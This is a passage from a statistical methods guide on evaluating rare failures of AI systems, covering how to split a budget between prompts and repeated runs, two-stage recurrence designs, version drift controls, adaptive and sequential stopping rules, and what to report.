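
where μ is the base rate, ρ is the intraclass correlation and the square bracket is the design effect. If the total number of runs, Nm, is fixed, the variance grows with m whenever ρ is above zero. One run per prompt is therefore best. With ρ = 0.3, ten runs each of 1,000 prompts are worth about 2,700 single runs of different prompts.

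As with clean records, the design effect matters only for claims about prompts beyond those tested. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) ran 16 models five times on each of 99 coding problems. Treating a model's 495 runs as independent typically made the interval about half as wide as it should have been for new problems and about twice as wide as it should have been for those 99.

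They also calculated how much unlimited repetition could improve the precision of the scores. Repetition averages out random variation between runs but not the differences between problems, so at best it multiplies the standard error by √ρ. The median ρ was 0.74, so unlimited runs of the same problems would narrow the interval by only 14%.

#### When prompts cost more than runs

New prompts are nearly free if the tester draws them from a log of real conversations. A new agent task is more expensive, because someone has to write it, build its environment and check the scoring. Suppose a new prompt costs as much as c runs. A budget worth B runs then pays for N = B/(c + m) prompts, and the variance is proportional to

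(c + m) × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/m] = cρ + (1 − ρ) + mρ + c(1 − ρ)/m

Only the last two terms depend on m. One grows as m increases and the other shrinks, and their sum is smallest when they are equal, which gives

best m = √[c(1 − ρ)/ρ]

With c = 10 and ρ = 0.3, the best m is √23.3, or about five runs per prompt. But when failures are rare and spread widely, ρ can be far lower. It was 0.002 in the opening example on shrinking correlations, which makes the best m about 70. The table below shows what happens if the tester guesses wrong, with a budget worth 15,000 runs.

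| Runs per prompt | Prompts | Standard error relative to the best design, if ρ = 0.3 | If ρ = 0.002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,364 | 1.29 | 2.91 |
| 5 | 1,000 | 1.00 | 1.52 |
| 10 | 750 | 1.06 | 1.25 |
| 20 | 500 | 1.23 | 1.09 |
| 70 | 188 | 1.94 | 1.00 |

A tester with no estimate of ρ would do reasonably well with 10 to 20 runs per prompt, which is at most about 25% worse than the best design in either column.

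Zhou and colleagues recommend estimating ρ from a pilot of two or three runs per problem. That worked for their coding problems, where failures were common. If the failure rate is 0.1%, three runs on each of 1,000 prompts will produce about three failures, which provide very little information about ρ.

#### Prompts that share a source

Prompts written from one template behave rather like repeated runs. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured this with a small mathematics model. Across draws of 100 problems, the score's standard deviation was 2.7 percentage points when each problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when the problems were ten variants each of ten templates. With ten templates, an ordinary 95% interval contained the true score only 51% of the time.

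Qiu used templates from other questions to estimate ρ between variants of a template at 0.74, then widened the intervals by the square root of the design effect. The widened intervals contained the true score in 93% to 98% of cases. Estimating ρ from other questions worked better than resampling the ten templates in the test itself, because ten templates give little information about how much templates differ. The correction worked less well for a score that counts whether a problem is solved at least once in 16 attempts, where coverage fell as low as 76%. Intervals for the share of prompts that ever fail are likely to have a similar problem.

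Data from earlier systems can also provide an estimate of ρ. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks, Qiu used ten earlier systems to predict how much the score would vary if 40 tasks came from only a few code repositories. With two or more repositories, the prediction was within 3% for the typical system. But ρ varied about tenfold between systems, so a value from an earlier model version is suitable only for planning.

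A tester may also have to choose between repeating a prompt and trying new wordings. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) found that differences between questions caused about 80% of the variance in a score on a general knowledge test. Using the budget for more questions, and then for more wordings, roughly halved the error.

### A two-stage design for recurrence

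Estimating recurrence requires at least two runs of a prompt, and the first must be a failure. Suppose one prompt in 150 fails 30% of the time and the rest never fail, so the base rate is 0.2% and the recurrence rate is 30%. A tester with 10,000 runs could run 5,000 prompts twice each. About 33 of them would be faulty, but only about three would fail both times. Running 500 prompts 20 times each would give many more repeated failures, but from only about three faulty prompts.

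It is more efficient to search widely first and then repeat the prompts that failed:

1. Run 10,000 prompts once each. At a base rate of 0.2%, about 20 will fail.
2. Have a person read the 20 transcripts and remove any false alarms.
3. Run the failed prompts 20 more times each, along with 200 prompts chosen at random from those that passed.

The second stage takes 220 × 20 = 4,400 runs, so the total is 14,400. Running all 10,000 prompts 20 times would take 200,000.

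#### Why the first failure doesn't count

The tester chose the 20 prompts because they had failed, so the first run gives no evidence about whether they fail again. Suppose every prompt had the same 0.2% chance of failing on each run. If the tester included the first run, each chosen prompt would have at least one failure in 21 runs, a rate of at least 4.8%, about 24 times the true rate. The 400 new runs alone would produce less than one failure on average, which correctly shows that the failures don't recur.

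Suppose that 120 of the 400 new runs fail. The estimated recurrence rate is 30%, and it needs no weights because prompts enter the failed group in proportion to how often they fail. Its precision depends on how the 120 failures are spread across the prompts. If all 20 prompts fail about 30% of the time, the standard error is 2.3 percentage points. If six always fail and 14 never do, the standard error is about 10 points, and more runs of the same prompts won't reduce it. The tester should therefore calculate the interval by resampling whole prompts.

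#### Weighting the two groups

To estimate the base rate from the second stage, the tester has to weight the groups by their share of the original 10,000 prompts. Each failed prompt represents only itself, while each of the 200 clean prompts represents 49.9 prompts, since 9,980 passed. Suppose the clean prompts fail in six of their 4,000 runs, or 0.15%. The estimate is

0.002 × 30% + 0.998 × 0.15% = 0.21%

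Without weights, the tester would divide 126 failures by 4,400 runs and get 2.9%, about 14 times too high. By the weighted calculation, about 70% of future failures would come from prompts that passed the first time.

The clean group also provides a check on the first stage. If nothing has changed between the stages, its expected failure rate is μ(1 − R)/(1 − μ), where μ is the base rate and R is the recurrence rate. With a base rate of 0.2% and a recurrence rate of 30%, that is 0.14%, or 5.6 failures in 4,000 runs. A much higher count would suggest that the system, its surroundings or the grader had changed.

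#### What 200 clean prompts can exclude

In this example about 67 of the 10,000 prompts are faulty, and 47 of them pass the first run. A random sample of 200 clean prompts, meaning those that passed the first run, has a 39% chance of containing none of the 47. If all 200 prompts pass every run, the tester can conclude only that fewer than about 1.5% of the clean prompts fail often, which allows for nearly 150 that do.

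The clean runs don't show that each of the 200 prompts is safe either. For one prompt named in advance, 20 clean runs give an upper bound of 14% on its failure rate. To bound all 200 at once, the corrected rule from Colombi and colleagues gives log(200/0.05)/20, or 41%. They warn that correcting only for the number of prompts that turned out clean makes the bound too low. They also use their bounds to decide when to stop sampling, which is when the bound drops below a chosen threshold. With the corrected rule and a threshold of 1%, each of the 200 prompts would need about 830 clean runs.

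If the main worry is faulty prompts that the first stage missed, it is better to use the same 4,000 runs to test 2,000 clean prompts twice each. The chance of seeing no failure then drops from 39% to about 1%. But two runs are too few to show how often each faulty prompt fails, so the tester would have to rerun the new failures as well. Neither version finds all 67 faulty prompts. Running every prompt 20 times almost certainly would, so an engineer who needs a complete list may still need all 200,000 runs.

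Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, studied a related design in which tasks are chosen for repetition without regard to earlier outcomes. They ran 880 coding tasks once and a random 220 of them a second time, using recorded results for 16 model configurations. Rare disagreement between the paired runs limited how much the unseen runs could change the score. The intervals were narrower on average than those from 1,100 randomly chosen runs in 15 of the 16 configurations, with a median reduction of 31%. They note that their guarantee would need a separate argument if earlier outcomes decided which tasks to repeat. The two-stage design does use earlier outcomes, so the tester can't apply their intervals and must keep the clean sample random, with a known chance of selection.

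### Dates and versions

Results from two rounds of testing can differ for many reasons besides a change in the model. Each of these steps removes one of those reasons.

| Step | What it rules out |
|---|---|
| Name the exact snapshot of each version | The service name pointed to a different model |
| Run both versions on the same days, in random order | A fault or setting affected only one version's test day |
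| Rerun the old snapshot on the new date | The tools, grader or provider's hardware changed |
| Repeat a fixed set of prompts | The new prompts were harder or easier |
| Add fresh prompts each time | A repair worked only on prompts already tested |

Naming the snapshot isn't enough, because a provider can change its safety filters, arithmetic precision or request routing while keeping the same version name (Żatuchin, 2026, *The Dice Roll Method*).

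An old snapshot can serve as a control for such changes. Suppose it failed in 10 of 10,000 runs in March, and a new version fails in 25 of 10,000 in June. Fisher's test gives a p-value of about 0.02, so the new version appears worse. But when the tester reruns the old snapshot in June, it fails 24 times. The two versions now look alike, and the rise since March probably comes from something they share. If the old snapshot had failed ten times again, the new version would be the more likely cause. A control can't detect a serving fault that affects only one version. Providers eventually retire old snapshots, so the tester has to run the comparison while both versions are available.

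Regrading the March transcripts in June takes even less work because it needs no new runs. If the June grader finds 24 failures in those transcripts, the grader has changed rather than the system.

Zhou and colleagues ran different models on different days over two weeks, and the provider's system processed the runs in an unknown order. They acknowledge that they couldn't have detected gradual drift. A tester comparing two versions can avoid this problem by sending each prompt to both versions close together in time, recording the time of each run, and having one grader score every response without knowing which version produced it.

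#### More runs per day or more days?

A fixed model snapshot doesn't change from day to day, but the tools and servers around it may. Suppose faults in them make the daily failure rate vary around 0.1%, with a standard deviation of 0.05 percentage points. With 10,000 runs on a single day, random sampling contributes a standard error of 0.032 points, and the day-to-day variation brings the total to 0.059. Spreading the same runs over ten days reduces the total to 0.035. Running 100,000 trials on one day would still leave it above 0.05, because every run shares that day's conditions.

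#### Fixed and fresh prompts

A fixed prompt set allows paired comparisons and shows whether old failures remain, but it becomes less informative as developers repair the failures it reveals. If the failure rate falls from 0.2% to 0.02% on the fixed prompts but stays at 0.2% on fresh ones, the developer has probably repaired those particular failures without making the system safer in general. Evaluators should also run the old snapshot on the fresh prompts, since an easier batch could otherwise look like progress.

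New prompts need to come from new sources. Qiu first separated planning data from test data by template, within each difficulty level. But templates at different levels came from the same original questions, so 28 to 37 of the questions used for planning also appeared in the test data. A tester who only changes the names and numbers in old prompts will have the same problem. Collecting one large pool at the start, grouping it by source, and sealing a random part of it for each future date is safer.

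### Letting early results direct later runs

The two-stage design uses results once to decide what to repeat, while *adaptive allocation* uses them after every run to decide what to run next. In *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, Kher, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave each prompt's pass rate its own beta distribution to estimate how many prompts pass more often than a threshold, such as 90% of the time. After each run, their program selects the prompt whose next result should most reduce the uncertainty about that number.

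On two agent benchmarks, this took 43% to 44% fewer runs than cycling through all the prompts. On a benchmark that compares two models' answers, it took less than half as many. But it saved almost no runs on JailbreakBench, a set of 100 harmful requests, when the threshold was a 95% refusal rate. GPT-4o mini refused most of the requests nearly every time, and confirming a rate above 95% takes many runs of each request, so the program could skip few of them. With thresholds of 80% or less, it saved 54% to 84% of the runs.

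For rare failures the threshold would have to be much stricter. Showing that one prompt passes more than 99.9% of the time takes about 3,000 runs without a failure, by the rule of three. In any practical test, it would stay uncertain whether nearly every prompt met that threshold, so adaptive allocation would probably save even less than it did on JailbreakBench.

To compare two systems, Kher and colleagues have the program choose the prompt that is most informative about both together, then run both on it. Choosing prompts separately for each system would test them on different prompts. In a simulation with one run for every two prompts, choosing jointly identified the better system 84% of the time, compared with 73% for cycling through the prompts.

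#### Stopping early

*Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes optstop, an AISI tool that ends a test once the Bayesian interval for the average score narrows to a set width, five percentage points by default. In nine tests with about 2,000 planned runs each, it would have avoided 57% to 97% of the runs while barely changing the scores.

The lowest success rate in those tests was about 5%. A five-point interval is far too wide for a failure rate of 0.1%, and the trials can satisfy the rule before any failure occurs. Optstop therefore has a safeguard that multiplies the interval's width by five when the estimated rate is close to zero. Pilditch tested it on simulated data with a rate of 0.65%. Without the safeguard, the program stopped after 120 trials and estimated 2.7%. With it, the program stopped after 910 and estimated 0.8%.

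The safeguard works only near zero, so a tester has to score failures as 1 and passes as 0. With the opposite coding, a system that fails 0.1% of the time scores 99.9%, and the safeguard never starts. The model also can't represent a prompt with a failure rate below 0.25%, so it would overestimate a base rate of 0.1% however many trials the tester ran. In simulations with moderate differences between prompts, intervals that should have contained the true value 94% of the time did so only about 80% of the time. Optstop may be useful for common behaviours, but it isn't suitable for failures that occur 0.1% of the time.

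### Why repeated checking inflates error

Suppose a tester wants to show that a system fails less than once in a thousand trials, and stops as soon as the 95% upper bound on the failure rate drops below 0.1%. The tester stops after 2,995 trials if there are no failures, about 4,740 if there is one, and about 6,300 if there are two. Each bound would be valid if the tester had fixed that number of trials in advance. But because the tester keeps checking, a system that fails exactly 0.1% of the time has several chances to pass wrongly. Its chance of having passed is 5% after 2,995 trials and about 12% after 10,000.

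A *confidence sequence* prevents this. It is a series of intervals, one after each trial, with at least a 95% chance that all of them contain the true rate, so the tester can stop at any time for any reason. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) uses one simple way to construct it, which is to divide the 5% chance of error among the checks. With three planned checks at 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000 trials, each could have a 1.67% chance of error. The upper bound on the failure rate after 3,000 clean trials would be 0.14% instead of 0.1%.

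A second construction works like a bet against a particular failure rate. To test the claim that the rate is at least 0.1%, the tester starts with a score of 1 and multiplies it after each trial by

(probability of the result if the rate is 0.01%) / (probability of the result if the rate is 0.1%)

A pass raises the score by about 0.09%, and a failure divides it by ten. If the true failure rate is 0.1% or higher, the score doesn't rise on average, and by Ville's inequality the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most one in 20. The tester can therefore check after every trial and conclude that the rate is below 0.1% as soon as the score reaches 20. That takes 3,327 trials if none fail, only 11% more than the fixed plan. Each failure adds about 2,560 trials.

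Hsu and Shekhar (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tracked a score like this for every possible average and kept the averages whose scores hadn't reached the limit. They also used earlier models' results to choose the most informative questions. Choosing questions uniformly at random worked better on some of their synthetic datasets.

Some confidence sequences are impractical for rare failures. A formula in *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the largest possible variance of a pass-or-fail result, which occurs at a failure rate of 50%. After 1,000 clean trials, its upper bound on the failure rate is 5.5%, compared with 0.3% from the rule of three. Lowering the bound to 0.1% would take about 3.4 million clean trials.

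Pilditch argues that Bayesian conclusions remain valid whatever the stopping rule, since they depend only on the prior and the data. This is true if the prior and the model are right, but it doesn't guarantee that a tester who stops at a convenient moment will make false claims only 5% of the time.

### Advice that its author withdrew

Advice on how to divide a budget depends on variance estimates, which are fragile when nearly every score is zero. In *Query Language Sensitivity in Automated Sentiment Scores of LLM Responses* (Żatuchin, 2026), a program scored 12,933 answers about companies as positive, negative or neutral, and 91.85% scored zero (neutral). An earlier version of the study used some of these data to recommend how to divide queries among repeats, prompts, providers and languages, but the corrected version withdraws that advice.

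Żatuchin gives three reasons. The calculation averaged over blocks of queries of unequal size, projected results for larger numbers of prompts from only three, and gave no uncertainty intervals. The correction lists the many zeros as a separate limitation, because the statistical model assumed normally distributed errors with equal variance. It also shows how much the result depended on a few scores. The language of the question accounted for 26% of the variance in the full data but only 5% without English, which had produced 591 of the 668 negative scores.

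*The Dice Roll Method*, which concerns repeated questions about brands, also had to withdraw a recommendation. Its first version set fixed levels of reliability for five, ten and 15 runs, but the underlying numbers had come from a program that generated artificial data. When Żatuchin recalculated reliability from real answers, five runs gave 0.96 across 250 different questions. For five versions of a single question they gave 0.27, with an interval from 0 to 0.52. The new version recommends a pilot and a formula instead, which in terms of ρ is

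runs per prompt = 4(1 − ρ)/ρ

This number of runs gives a measurement reliability of 0.80. It is about nine for ρ = 0.3 and about 2,000 for ρ = 0.002. The formula is sound, but a tester who has seen only a few failures won't know which value of ρ applies, and should report a range of designs.

### What to report

A report on rare failures should give readers enough information to redo the main calculations:

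- The number of failures and trials, with the rule for what counts as each, and the number of separate prompts, templates and test days behind them.
- How many prompts failed once, twice and so on, out of how many runs. Readers can estimate ρ from these counts but not from an overall rate.
- The unit of comparison, and whether the intervals apply to the tested prompts or to new ones.
- How the analysis handled clustering, and where the value of ρ came from if the data couldn't supply it.
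- Which prompts the tester ran again, how they were selected and with what weights, and whether the recurrence estimate left out the first failure.
- Snapshot names, dates, settings and grader version, and the results of any control runs.
- The stopping rule, and how often the tester looked at the results before stopping.
- Any statistic that was undefined because there were no failures, marked as undefined rather than as 0 or 1, with the number of trials and an upper bound on the failure rate.
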